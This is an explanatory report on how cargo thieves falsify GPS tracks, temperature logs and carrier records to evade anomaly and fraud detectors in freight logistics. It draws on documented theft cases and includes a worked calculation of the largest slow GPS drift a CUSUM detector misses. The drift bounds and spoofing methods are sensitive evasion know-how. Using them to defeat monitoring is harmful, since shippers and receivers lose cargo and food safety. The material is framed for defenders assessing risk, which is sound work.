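# Sensor spoofing and transaction manipulation against learned anomaly detectors in logistics

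## Logistics data, the models that check it, and what an attacker wants

Sensor spoofing and transaction manipulation are ways of deceiving the software that monitors freight. Shippers, brokers and carriers collect positions, temperature readings and business records for every load in transit. Their staff could not read all these data, so they rely on software to pick out the loads that need a person's attention. This software includes anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and raise an alarm when new data depart from it, and fraud models, which learn from labelled past cases and score how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent. Both use data that come largely from outside the firm, such as readings from a device on another company's trailer or a form filled in by an unfamiliar carrier. Anyone who can falsify those data may be able to steal a load, or deliver a spoiled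 one, without setting off an alarm.

### One refrigerated truckload

For example, a food processor in Salinas, California, might need to send twenty pallets of bagged salad to a supermarket warehouse in Denver. The processor hires a freight broker, who advertises the job on a load board, a website where carriers find and bid on loads. A small trucking company wins the load and sends a driver with a refrigerated trailer, who delivers the salad two days later. A tracker on the trailer reports its position every ten seconds, and the refrigeration unit reports its temperature every minute. The two-day trip produces 17,280 positions and 2,880 temperatures, but perhaps twenty business records.

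The positions come from a receiver that calculates its location and time using signals from global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. Reporting every ten seconds is fast. Kinney's help page for one make of trailer tracker, *How often does FleetPulse send data?*, lists intervals of five or ten minutes for most models while the trailer is moving or coupled to a tractor, and six to 24 hours otherwise. Several models also report immediately when a door opens or the trailer starts to move. The tractor keeps its own position record. Most long-haul trucks in the United States carry an electronic logging device, which tracks the driver's working hours. Under the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated text of federal regulations, the device must automatically record time, position, miles and engine hours, and log them at least once an hour while the truck is moving. Each recorded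 position is accurate only to about a mile, which is too coarse to tell a warehouse from the yard next door.

Neither device detects what is inside the trailer. Somebody has to match the truck to a shipment, often by typing a trailer number or a shipping-document number, and this fails often enough that firms have built models to repair the matches. *Intelligent Truck Matching in Full Truckload Shipments using Ping2Hex approach* (Ramdas, Mathew and colleagues, 2026) describes one that project44, a freight-tracking company, uses for loads whose truck identifiers are missing or wrong because of device errors, lost data or inconsistent manual entry. A genuine track attached to the wrong load misleads a dispatcher as much as a false one. Dispatchers use the track to estimate arrival times and to decide whether an unplanned stop warrants a call to the driver or the police.

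Temperature is one part of telemetry, the readings that a vehicle, trailer or container sends automatically. Samsara's *Integrate with Thermo King TracKing*, a guide to connecting one make of refrigeration unit to a fleet dashboard, lists the set point (the temperature the unit should hold), the temperature of the air leaving the unit and of the air returning to it, fuel level, engine hours and alarms. A manager can also use the connection to change the temperature, switch the unit off or clear its alarms remotely. Samsara advertises minute-by-minute logs, the same rate as in the Salinas example, for customers and for food-safety compliance. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, an unexpected door opening or a sudden loss of fuel, tied to a location, can quickly point to a theft.

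Temperature readings help decide whether a shop may sell chilled food such as salad. *Sanitary Transportation of Human and Animal Food* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017) normally requires the shipper of food that needs cooling for safety to give the carrier an operating temperature in writing. A carrier that has accepted responsibility by contract must show, on request, that it kept to that temperature, and the receiver must check for signs of serious temperature abuse. Anyone in the chain who learns of a possible material failure of temperature control must keep the food off the market until a qualified person has found it safe. The eCFR still carried these rules in June 2026. An attacker can use falsely low readings to get spoiled salad onto the shelf, or falsely high ones to get a good load condemned.

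Transaction records are business entries. For this load they include the posting on the load board, the carrier's bid, the agreed rate, any change to the carrier's telephone number or bank account, the bill of lading (the document that describes the goods and travels with them), the signed proof of delivery and the invoice. People at four companies write them. The records determine which carrier gets the load, which driver the dock staff let leave with it and which account receives the money. They also set the standard against which the telemetry is checked. According to Produce Blue Book (2018), a reference service for the produce trade, the carrier first looks on the bill of lading for the temperature to maintain. If somebody changes 1 °C to 7 °C on that document, a trailer running at 7 °C produces an accurate log that shows no fault.

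### Four kinds of model and their scores

Much of the checking involves no learning. Omnitracs' *Trailer Details*, a settings page for fleet software, lets the user enter a target temperature, a tolerance and the time a reading may stay out of range before the system reports it. A literature review cited in *Beyond Thresholds* (2026) found that monitoring of refrigerated freight still consists largely of such reactive limits. A fixed limit catches a warm trailer but misses a probe that reports exactly 1.0 °C for two days while the doors open and close. Trained models can catch that kind of anomaly, and the four kinds below do so in different ways.

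A prediction model estimates each reading from what came before it, and perhaps from the weather, the speed and the route. If $x_t$ is the reported value at time $t$ and $\hat{x}_t$ the value the model expected, the score is the size of the residual:

$$r_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$$

At 60 miles an hour the trailer covers about 270 metres between position reports, so a jump of three kilometres leaves a large residual. Training requires a history of ordinary trips but no fraud labels. The alarm limit cannot sensibly be tighter than the model's usual error. *Adaptive-Sensorless Monitoring of Shipping Containers* (2025) presents a model that predicts the temperature inside containers with an average error of about 2.3 °C, so a limit of 1 °C would constantly flag legitimate loads. The model also uses live telemetry to correct its predictions, which removes systematic error but presumably gives anyone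 who falsifies the live readings some influence over those predictions.

Reconstruction models score a whole record, or a stretch of readings, at once. The usual choice is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. After training on ordinary data, it rebuilds ordinary combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the score is the rebuilding error, commonly $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, where $\hat{x}$ now stands for the rebuilt input. This suits cases where each value is plausible but the combination is not, such as a trailer door that opens at motorway speed. Gao's Leiden master's thesis, *Logistics Anomaly Detection* (2024), applies one-class autoencoders, which train only on normal records, to delivery data. The anomalies there are mainly late deliveries, which nobody was trying to hide. Training again takes no fraud labels,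 but it does require being fairly sure that the "normal" records are normal.

Isolation forests work on separate records and need no sequence, which makes them a natural fit for bookings. Suppose the broker describes each booking by its price per mile, the age of the carrier's account, the hours between booking and pickup, and the distance from the carrier's usual routes. The algorithm draws a random subsample of bookings, picks one of these features at random, picks a random value within its range and splits the bookings there. It goes on splitting each part until every booking stands alone or the tree reaches a set depth, and then grows many more trees from other subsamples. An odd booking tends to end up alone after few splits. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, give the standard score:

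$$s(x,\psi)=2^{-E[h(x)]/c(\psi)}, \qquad c(\psi)=2H_{\psi-1}-\frac{2(\psi-1)}{\psi}$$

Here $E[h(x)]$ is the average number of splits on the path to booking $x$, $\psi$ is the size of the subsample, and $H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. $c(\psi)$ is a typical path length for a subsample of that size. With 256 bookings it is about 10.2, so a booking that takes an average of 10.2 splits to isolate scores 0.5, and one isolated after four scores 0.76. *Anomaly Detection in Beehives* (2021) gives the usual reading, in which scores near 1 indicate an anomaly and scores around 0.5 or below indicate normal data. The forest needs no labels, but it can suffer from what Szalai and Horváth call masking, in which a tight cluster of anomalies looks like a dense normal region. Small subsamples reduce the effect, but forty fraudulent bookings that follow one pattern may still be harder to isolate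 than a single one.

Of the four models, gradient-boosted trees are the one used for fraud. Training builds small decision trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their outputs to get $f(x)$. The formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$ converts this sum to a probability. The trees need labelled examples of both classes. Ramdas and colleagues, who use the method to match trucks to shipments, had 150,000 true pairs from ordinary deliveries and constructed 350,000 wrong ones from trucks that approached the same pickup point but went elsewhere. Fraud labels are harder to get because someone must first have noticed the fraud.

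*Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated business tasks for AI agents, shows how wrong such labels can be, because the simulation records who really is a thief. In one task, an automatic risk engine had warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. Of the 456 it never deactivated, 254 were also thieves. A model trained on that history would learn from a class of "honest" couriers who were mostly thieves. Even with good labels, Szalai and Horváth note, supervised models tend to overfit known patterns and miss new ones.

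In all four cases, the system alerts someone when the score exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$. A lower $\tau$ catches more events but also flags more honest loads. Systems may use several thresholds. The matching system at project44 sorts candidate trucks into high, medium and low confidence, and if none reaches the minimum, it assigns no truck and waits for more position reports. Thresholds are hard to choose because what counts as an anomaly depends on the user, as Müller (2025) argues from experience at Microsoft in *Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection*. One of Müller's examples is a grocery chain with thermometers in its cooling trucks. A brief, extreme spike doesn't concern the people responsible for the food, since the cargo space cannot heat and cool that fast, but the maintenance team wants to replace the sensor. A security team would also have reason to investigate,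 because a physically impossible reading can be a sign of tampering.

### Three aims and four places to falsify

Evasion means altering the data a trained model receives so that it misses an event. In the Salinas example, a thief drives the trailer to a warehouse in Nevada while the reported positions continue along the road to Denver at a believable speed. Müller formally defines a reading as anomalous when its probability, given the earlier readings, falls below a limit, and assumes that anomalies arise at random from some other distribution. A thief can instead pick false positions that are highly probable, which helps explain why the false route is hard to catch.

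In alarm flooding, the attacker causes so many false alarms that staff ignore them or raise the threshold. Jamming, which drowns out satellite signals so that the receiver reports no position, could do this. For example, trailers on the Denver route might lose their position near the same truck stop every night, while every load arrives intact. By the third week the dispatcher has muted the alert for that stretch, and in the fourth week the salad is stolen there. Müller points out that a large grocery chain may have tens of thousands of temperature series, and that separate alerts for each could overwhelm the operators even without an attack.

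Poisoning is a slower attack, in which the attacker feeds falsified data into training or retraining so that the model later accepts what it should flag. For example, a dishonest carrier delivers every load on time for several months but sends false positions that show a half-hour stop at a yard off the usual route. After monthly retraining, the model treats the stop as part of the journey, and a real stop at that yard, with the doors open, scores as normal. Alarm flooding can also lead to poisoning without further effort by the attacker. If staff close the nuisance alarms as "false" and the firm trains its next fraud model on those decisions, any alarms they closed by mistake become wrong labels in the training data.

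An attacker can pursue any of these aims starting at one of four points. The attacker can change the physical conditions, which the sensor then measures correctly. The attacker can also make the sensor itself misread its surroundings, as in GNSS spoofing, which sends counterfeit satellite signals that the receiver accepts as genuine. The other two options are to alter a correct reading on its way to the server or to change the entry after it arrives. For transaction records, the person or scanner that first records an event as data takes the place of the sensor.

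| What the attacker falsifies | Position | Temperature | Transaction record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | The tracker travels on to Denver in another vehicle | The probe sits in cold air while the salad warms | A thief arrives at the dock posing as the carrier's driver |
| The sensor | Counterfeit signals give the receiver a false position | An altered probe reads 1 °C at any temperature | A driver types in the wrong trailer number |
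| The message | False reports replace the tracker's own | False readings replace the unit's own | A forged email gives a new bank account for the carrier |
| The database entry | Someone with a login edits the stored track | Someone edits the log before the receiver asks for it | Someone changes the carrier's telephone number in the broker's files |

The distinction matters because a protection at one point in the data's path does little against manipulation at earlier points. For instance, a cryptographic signature on each temperature message lets the server detect changes made in transit, but a reading from a probe in the wrong place still carries a valid signature.

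### Measuring a detector

The false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that the detector flags. Any quoted rate should specify what counts as a case, because a rate of 0.01% per position report still means one or two false alarms on every two-day trip. Detection delay is the time between the start of an event and the alarm. Some of this delay is deliberate, such as the time a temperature may stay out of range before the system reports it. During a theft, a ten-minute delay on a motorway lets the trailer get some ten miles away. Müller complains that several recent measures in the research literature disregard delay, and that the main benchmarks let an algorithm fit the whole series before it scores any part of it. A live detector has only the readings up to the present, so its results may well be worse than its published score.

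Fraud models are usually evaluated by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraud, and recall is the share of all frauds that the model flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging traces the curve, and the area under it measures how well the model ranks rare fraud cases above honest ones. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores roughly the proportion of fraud in the data, about 0.001 if one booking in a thousand is fraudulent, so a PR-AUC of 0.3 can be respectable in one data set and poor in another. The score also depends on accurate labels. If the labels came from the courier history in *Argo-Bench*, ranking an uncaught thief first would lower a model's score.

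## Finding out who can falsify which records

Before choosing a detector or setting a threshold, the broker in the Salinas example needs to know which of the detector's inputs a thief could change. A table with a row for each field and a column for each kind of attacker is enough. Each cell lists where that attacker could falsify the field (in the world, at the sensor, in the message or in the database entry) and what access the change requires, such as a login or a few minutes alone with the trailer.

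The rows should be the fields that the model scores, which are often derived from the incoming data. For example, "distance from the carrier's usual routes" depends on the carrier's name, the load's route and a history of past trips, and a thief who controls any of these can shift it. For the salad load, suppose the trucking company owns the trailer and its tracker, a tracking firm stores the readings and passes them to the broker, and the broker also tracks the driver's phone through another company. The attackers are a dishonest driver, a thief who has taken over the trucking company's email and logins, an outsider who can get near the truck, and an employee of the tracking firm.

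| Field | Dishonest driver | Thief in the carrier's account | Outsider near the truck | Insider at the tracking firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trailer position | World: moves the tracker to another vehicle, given a few minutes alone | Database: assigns a different trailer's tracker to the load, with the fleet login | Sensor: jams or sends counterfeit signals while in range | Database: edits the track, with write access |
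| Tractor position | World: hands the trailer to a second tractor | Database: names a different truck for the load | Sensor: as above | No access if another firm stores it |
| Phone position | World: leaves the phone in another car | Message: gives the broker an accomplice's number | Sensor: as above | No access |
| Temperature | World: moves the probe into colder air | Database: clears alarms remotely, with the fleet login | No access while the doors stay shut | Database: edits the log |
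| Door state | Sensor: keeps the switch closed | No access | Sensor: the same, while the trailer is parked | Database: edits the log |
| Carrier's name, account age and usual routes | No access | Message: books under the honest carrier's name | No access | Database: alters past trips |
| Carrier's telephone number and bank account | No access | Message or database: emails a change, or edits a registry entry | No access | No access |
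| Price, and hours from booking to pickup | No access | Message: chooses both when bidding | No access | No access |
| Destination and temperature on the bill of lading | Message: alters the paper on the way | Message: sends the driver an altered copy | No access | No access |
| Proof of delivery | Sensor: signs for the receiver | Message: uploads a forged copy | No access | No access |

A real table would name the logins and the people who hold them, but even this rough one shows how uneven access is. The outsider near the truck can falsify the positions and little else, while the thief in the carrier's account can falsify something in almost every row. Reading down a column also shows which checks are weaker than they look because one person can falsify both of the records being compared. For example, a driver who leaves both the trailer's tracker and the phone in a friend's car produces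 two tracks that agree perfectly.

The broker should note in each row what the detector does when the field stops arriving. A prediction model cannot compute a residual for a missing reading, and a parked trailer's tracker often stops reporting for harmless reasons. In any later test of the fraud model, a simulated thief should change only the fields that the finished table shows a real thief could change.

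### A hijacked carrier account, step by step

The column for the carrier's account matches the thefts that US investigators describe in most detail. The FBI's public warning *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (30 April 2026) traces these thefts from the first email to the resale of the goods.

The thieves begin by writing to a carrier in a broker's name, with a link to an agreement to sign or a bad review to answer. The link leads to a copy of a real website, and a carrier that opens the file there installs ordinary remote-management software that secretly gives the thieves control of its computers. They use hijacked accounts to post fake loads on load boards, sometimes tens of thousands of them, and send the same kind of link to carriers that bid. A fraud model that learned normal prices from load-board postings might have learned partly from these fake loads.

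The thieves then pose as the captured carrier and bid on real loads. They change the carrier's contact details with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the US regulator of trucking companies, and update its insurance so that it can accept goods it did not carry before. A broker who looks up the carrier's number with the regulator and calls to confirm the booking may therefore reach the thieves. Once they have accepted a load, the thieves pass it to another carrier without the broker's knowledge, a practice called double brokering. The driver who arrives at the dock may know only part of the plan, or none of it, and works from a bill of lading on which the thieves have changed the destination. At an intermediate stop, accomplices transfer the goods to a driver who is in on the theft. Some thieves later demand a ransom from the broker for the location of the load.

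In the Salinas example, an honest driver could take the salad to a warehouse in Nevada with every position report correct. If a prediction model takes the destination from the broker's own booking, which still lists Denver, the residual grows once the truck leaves the Denver road. The trip looks ordinary if the model instead uses a document that came back from the carrier. The FBI notice recommends confirming pickups through a second channel and keeping photographs of drivers, licences and trucks, but it does not mention GPS or detectors.

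Court records confirm that thieves can use honest drivers. According to Transport Topics' *Inside a $10.1M cargo theft ring*, Aivaras Zigmantas worked with others to steal about 90 shipments between March 2020 and September 2023. A federal judge in Chicago sentenced him to five years in prison. In some of these thefts, a real trucking company's driver had already picked up the load when Zigmantas, posing as an employee of the broker, redirected the truck to a warehouse he chose. The group replaced each set of false identities after about a month, when companies began to notice the missing loads. A fraud model retrained monthly on confirmed cases would keep learning names the thieves had already abandoned, so it would have to rely on patterns that stay the same when the names change.

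Some thieves buy a carrier's account instead of hijacking one. FreightCaviar, a freight-brokerage news site, traced a batch of missing loads, including golf carts, to a carrier whose owner had sold his registration number. Someone had then changed the carrier's telephone number on a vetting platform. The firm was genuine on paper, but it was based in Illinois, ran one trailer within a 300-mile radius, had never operated in California, where the loads were, and had been off the road for 90 days. The account's age would have made it look normal to a model, but the loads' distance from the carrier's usual routes should have raised the anomaly score. To disguise that distance, a buyer needs a history of false trips, which takes time to build.

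The case closest to the salad load involves frozen crab. According to Overdrive's *FBI details double-brokering cargo theft scheme in felony charges for driver*, which draws on charging documents, a shipper advertised 33,750 pounds of snow crab, worth about $325,000, to be hauled from Massachusetts to Florida. Someone with access to a real carrier's email account booked the load. When the shipper asked for a picture of the truck, the driver allegedly sent a picture, supplied by an accomplice, of the real carrier's truck. The shipper also tracked the driver's phone, but lost the signal the next day, and the crab went to a warehouse in Queens, New York. Prosecutors have since widened the case to more than $800,000 of goods, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *New York Man Charged in Multi-State Cargo-Theft Conspiracy*. The allegations are unproven. If they are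 true, the driver controlled both of the shipper's extra checks on him, the photograph and the phone.

### What the theft figures count

The FBI puts cargo theft losses in the United States and Canada at nearly $725 million in 2025, up 60% from 2024. Confirmed thefts rose 18%, from 2,243 to 2,646 according to Heavy Duty Trucking, and the average value per theft rose 36%, to $273,990. Multiplying the 2025 count by that average gives almost exactly $725 million, so the total evidently covers only confirmed thefts.

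CargoNet, part of the data firm Verisk, collects theft reports and also publishes a broader count of incidents, which barely changed from 2024 to 2025. Testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) gave 3,625 incidents for 2024, and Heavy Duty Trucking gives 3,594 for 2025. Of the 2025 incidents, 1,839 (51%) were strategic thefts, in which the thief obtains the load by deception. The rest include straight thefts, in which someone breaks into a trailer or drives it away. Strategic theft covers account takeover as well as double brokering and the misuse of carrier numbers. By mid-2026 thieves had become even more selective. TechSpot reports that incidents in CargoNet's latest quarter fell 26% from a year earlier while the value stolen more than doubled.

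Reporting to CargoNet is voluntary, and other estimates are far higher. Transport Topics cites an American Transportation Research Institute estimate of $6.6 billion a year, nine times the CargoNet total. The Senate testimony includes a National Insurance Crime Bureau estimate of $15 billion to $35 billion. Public estimates vary too much for anyone to derive the share of bookings that are fraudulent, so a broker who needs that share to interpret a PR-AUC has to estimate it from its own losses.

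### Trackers removed, silenced and falsified

The most valuable loads of 2026 have been equipment for data centres. In October NBC News reported that thieves had taken more than $100 million of it in transit since June. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises two of the cases. In one, a driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer to Fayetteville, Georgia, and the trailer turned up days later in a lot without its $13 million of equipment. In the other, a $10 million server rack bound for Texas disappeared after a similar ramming, and an unknown person had manipulated its GPS tracker.

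RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) reproduces part of Ars Technica's account, which refers to spoofed tracking coordinates in one of the largest thefts, presumably the same one. The headline's plural "thieves" is based on that single case. Neither account of the NBC report gives the method. The thief could have driven the tracker along the expected route in another vehicle, sent counterfeit satellite signals, replaced the tracker's messages or used a stolen login to change what the owner saw. These methods fall in different columns of the table and call for different defences. The theft is good evidence that thieves falsify tracks, but not of which method they use.

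Drivers may have been part of some of these thefts. TechSpot, citing a report in Wired, describes two earlier cases in California in which cars hit the private escorts and the trucks drove on. The freight security consultant who described the cases said that both carriers had used recently sold registration numbers. He and two other industry sources suspected the drivers, but Wired could not verify the incidents. A driver planted in an honest company is harder for a fraud model to catch than a hijacked account, because the booking is genuine. The trade site Carrier Atlas credits Scott Cornell, an insurance-industry specialist in cargo crime, with noticing the pattern from small oddities across several thefts, such as trucks parked in unexplained places and routes that did not match the plan. None of these proved fraud alone. Anomaly detectors are designed to combine weak signs like these,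 but they can do so only if the driver has left the position data intact.

Many thieves just remove or disable the tracker. The indictment in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Vagan Gulian* (2026) alleges that a group stole about $10 million of goods by impersonating carriers, altering delivery addresses and removing trackers from the cargo. The alleged thefts included cheap food, such as a load of 23,400 dozen eggs worth about $51,000. The indictment alleges no GPS spoofing. In Florida, members of another alleged ring searched stolen trailers for trackers and disabled them, according to Overdrive's *$7.8 million cargo theft ring charged in Florida*. Thieves who overlook a tracker can lose the load. In June 2026, a tracker that kept transmitting helped investigators near Chicago find a trailer with about $300,000 of copper wire, according to TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are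 now stealing millions in data center hardware*.

Removing a tracker takes little time. Frankel reported in the Washington Post on 9 March 2026 that a thief in Reno, Nevada, took 14 minutes to steal a trailer holding an estimated $15.5 million of Apple products and computer chips, and that a detective later found its tracker in the dirt near a motorway. Techstrong.it, summarising the newspaper's reporting, describes a man who came to a shipping company in Salt Lake City posing as the driver for a load to Texas. The load was 40 server racks and more than 100,000 memory modules, worth about $31 million, and the authorities found the trailer abandoned days later. If a company in that position were tracking the impostor's phone, he could switch it off somewhere on the expected route. A detector that scored only the positions it received might then flag nothing on the trip. To catch such a theft,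 it would have to treat the loss of signal as an event, and for a load of that value it would have to do so within minutes.

### Counterfeit signals on the road

In *GPS Spoofing*, Schneier (2008) quotes a researcher who put a satellite-signal simulator, a device made for testing receivers, in one truck and fooled the receiver in another from about 30 feet away. The range depended on the power of the equipment, so a truck farther away than that is not necessarily safe today. A dishonest driver is in range for the whole trip, whereas an accomplice in a following car would have to stay in range for as long as the false track had to last. The test did not show whether a model that compared the track with other data would have raised an alarm.

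Heavy Duty Trucking calls GPS spoofing a common tactic, and the National Motor Freight Traffic Association calls it prevalent in a passage quoted in RF Design's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Targets Trucking*. Trade sources' main public example is the 2024 theft of two truckloads of a celebrity chef's tequila. Work Truck reports that the thieves used forged documents, cloned websites and spoofed GPS signals, and that the tracking system showed both loads as "in transit" while the tequila was being taken elsewhere. But this was also a double-brokering fraud, and someone who poses as the carrier often supplies the tracking feed too, so they can make a load appear "in transit" without transmitting any radio signal. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose researchers have built a spoofing detector for trucks, cites the theft as an example of GPS spoofing but says the case was not part of their research.

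Mexico's government estimated in 2020 that 85% of cargo thefts involved GPS interference, a figure that has been widely repeated. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, says in its 2026 post that these thefts involved "some form of GPS interference device". Its *GPS spoofing helps in $1,000,000 theft of celebrity tequila* (2024) calls the devices "jammers", a term the foundation thinks probably includes spoofers. Jamming leaves a gap in the tracking record rather than a false track, so the 85% figure can't be used as an estimate of spoofing alone. The foundation knows of no comparable statistics for the United States.

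### Which route is likelier

For an ordinary load, account takeover and similar frauds seem much more likely than radio spoofing. Federal investigators describe them in detail, a judge has sentenced one organiser, and deception of this general kind accounts for half of the incidents that CargoNet recorded in 2025. They also take less effort. With one stolen login, a thief can work from another continent, target many loads, and change the carrier's identity, telephone number and paperwork together. Counterfeit signals change only the reported position of one truck at a time, and a thief who just wants the truck to disappear from tracking can switch off the phone.

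However, the evidence may understate how often spoofing happens. RNTF points out that the United States has no wide-area system for detecting GPS interference, and investigators have little reason to suspect the receiver when a false track succeeds. If the thieves also impersonated a carrier, the police may well record the impersonation and look no further. A $10 million server rack is worth enough for thieves to ram an escort, so a broker arranging its shipment should assume that someone may falsify the track. For a load of salad, the broker would do better to look first at who can change a telephone number or a delivery address.

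The insider at the tracking firm is the least documented of the four attackers, and none of these cases involves one. But Heavy Duty Trucking reports that thieves use stolen credentials to tracking portals, and an outsider with such a login may be able to do much of what an employee can. How much the outsider can do depends on whether the portal lets users edit records or only view them. A broker can ask the tracking firm which it allows.

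The largest gap in these accounts is that none identifies a trained model that was checking the stolen load, so there is no score or threshold to examine. The victims may have had no such model, or they may have had one that gave the load a normal score or raised an alarm that nobody acted on. The cases show which fields thieves change, but they provide no miss rate for any detector. A broker can start to fill this gap by keeping, for every missing load, the data as they arrived, the model's score at each step and a record of when a person first looked.

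## Finding which false positions a detector misses

A broker can learn much of what a position detector misses before a theft occurs, because the misses follow from the detector's rules. Most such detectors use a motion model to predict the vehicle's next position. The residual, which is the difference between the predicted and reported positions, is large for some false tracks and almost zero for others. For slow drift, a short algebraic calculation gives the largest shift that raises no alarm.

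### How false tracks look to a motion model

The standard motion model is the Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of position and velocity. When a report arrives, the filter moves its old estimate forward by the elapsed time to get a predicted position $\hat{x}_t$, and then corrects it by a share of the residual $r_t$:

$$\text{new estimate} = \hat{x}_t + K r_t$$

The gain $K$ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when the filter is configured for accurate reports and rough predictions. At $K = 1$ the filter moves its estimate all the way from the predicted position to the reported one, and at $K = 0.2$ it moves a fifth of the way. A similar step corrects the velocity. Unless the gain is zero, false reports pull later predictions towards the false track.

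A sudden jump, such as three kilometres in ten seconds, is the easiest to catch. But the residual stays large only until the filter adjusts to the new track. If the false positions then continue at a believable speed, they fit the predictions again, and a rule that requires many bad reports in a row may never raise an alarm.

In slow drift, the attacker increases the false offset with each report by no more than the receiver's ordinary error. No single residual looks unusual, but the false track moves steadily away from the true one.

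Replayed routes are even harder to detect. If an attacker records an honest trip and resends it with new timestamps, the residuals are those of an honest trip. A search of stored tracks could find an exact copy, since two real trips don't repeat each other's errors to the metre, but a slightly altered copy would pass. Inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own acceleration and turning, offer only limited help. *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems* (2018) presents algorithms that search a road network for a false route that would also fit the inertial readings from the real one. They let an attacker take a vehicle far from its intended destination without raising an alarm, even though the system monitored both GPS and inertial data. One of the paper's examples is a parolee with an ankle monitor who, like a dishonest driver, carries the tracker and chooses where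 to go.

When reports resume after a gap, the motion model can test only whether the truck could have covered the distance. After a 20-minute gap, a truck capable of 70 miles an hour could be anywhere within about 23 miles of its last reported position, so any position within that radius passes.

### How far a slow drift can go

A detector that tests each report on its own never adds up small shifts. The cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, does add them up:

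$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + d_t - k), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_t > h$$

Here $d_t$ is the size of the residual in metres, $k$ is an allowance for ordinary error, and $h$ is the alarm threshold. The sum grows when residuals exceed the allowance and otherwise falls towards zero.

Suppose the model takes the truck's movement from its wheel speed and heading, which the attacker cannot change, but restarts from each reported position. Ignoring noise, $d_t$ is then the extra shift that the attacker adds with report $t$. Since $S_t$ is never less than $S_{t-1} + d_t - k$, adding up $T$ reports from $S_0 = 0$ gives

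$$S_T \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t - kT.$$

If no alarm sounds, $S_T \le h$, and therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t \le kT + h.$$

With an allowance of 5 metres, a threshold of 50 metres and 360 reports an hour, the total is $5 \times 360 + 50 = 1{,}850$ metres. The attacker reaches this total with one 55-metre shift followed by 359 shifts of 5 metres, all in the same direction.

This drift amounts to about one mile an hour, which is too slow to hide a truck leaving the motorway at full speed but enough to falsify where a truck stops. After six hours of driving, a false track that ran at about 61 miles an hour instead of 60 would be at the limit, 10,850 metres ahead of the truck. If the driver then pulled into a thief's yard, the dispatcher might see a stop at an ordinary truck stop farther along the road.

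The broker could reduce the drift with a smaller allowance. An allowance of 1 metre lowers the hourly limit to 410 metres. But the allowance has to exceed the average error on honest data, or the sum keeps rising until it causes a false alarm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) derives the equivalent condition for a version of the test used in industrial plants. A lower gain also reduces the drift. With $K = 0.2$ and the original settings, the attacker can shift the track by a little over 400 metres in an hour. But the model then depends more on wheel speed and heading, and small errors in those build up over a long trip.

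None of these limits holds if the model estimates the truck's speed from earlier position reports, as it must when the broker receives only a tracker's feed. The model then tests only whether a truck could have driven the reported track, so a false track at constant speed fits perfectly wherever the truck really is. A parked trailer could appear to pull away and reach 60 miles an hour in nine minutes with no residual above 5 metres. Real trucks accelerate much faster than that, so the detector would have to allow larger residuals to avoid flagging them, and the false departure could then be quicker.

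Murguia and Ruths analyse an attacker stronger than most thieves, one who knows the model, reads the true measurements as they arrive, and can cancel the noise in them. The best attack has the same shape as the one above: it uses up whatever remains below the threshold in one step and then stays at the allowance. Murguia and Ruths point out that the first step requires knowing the current value of the sum, which the system never transmits. Keeping that value secret makes little difference in the freight example, because an attacker who skips the large first step loses only 50 of the 1,850 metres. Noise is a greater obstacle. Someone who replaces a tracker's messages may have the true readings and can allow for the noise, but someone sending counterfeit signals from a following car probably cannot, and would have to drift more slowly to avoid detection.

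Murguia and Ruths also compare the cumulative sum with a test that scores one reading at a time. For two measured quantities and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, their formula implies that the single-reading test lets an attacker cause an error about 1.5 to 2.1 times as large as the cumulative sum does. In their simulated chemical reactor, which used other settings, the ratio was 1.28. The cumulative sum is better, but by less than its reputation might suggest. The error levels off in the reactor because its temperatures tend to settle, but nothing corrects a truck's estimated position, so that error can grow for as long as the attack lasts.

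*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes an attacker who falsifies readings for a while, pauses until the sum has fallen, and begins again. Strict limits on false alarms force the operator to set a high threshold, which lets this attacker falsify more before each pause. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a test of whether the residuals still look random, which limits how often an attacker can push the sum to its threshold. The ceiling of $kT + h$ applies only to attackers who avoid every alarm. According to *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017), attackers who set off alarms at the usual false-alarm rate can cause arbitrarily large errors unless the operator adds further checks. If a dispatcher expects one false alarm a day and dismisses it, a thief could make a large jump in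 the readings and have that alarm dismissed too.

### A detector for regional spoofing at sea

The largest search for false positions with a motion model comes from shipping. Ships broadcast their identity and GNSS position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so a ship whose receiver accepts counterfeit signals also broadcasts the false position. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology (2026) searched AIS records of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They used fixed rules and a clustering algorithm rather than a model trained on past cases, so their results are limited evidence of how well learned detectors work.

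The first stage examines each ship separately. A Kalman filter predicts the ship's position as if it held its speed and heading between reports. A report is anomalous if it lies more than 5 km from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or puts the ship on land. An episode begins when at least 70% of the reports in a full 30-minute window are anomalous, and it ends after 120 clean minutes. If more than seven minutes pass between two reports, the filter restarts.

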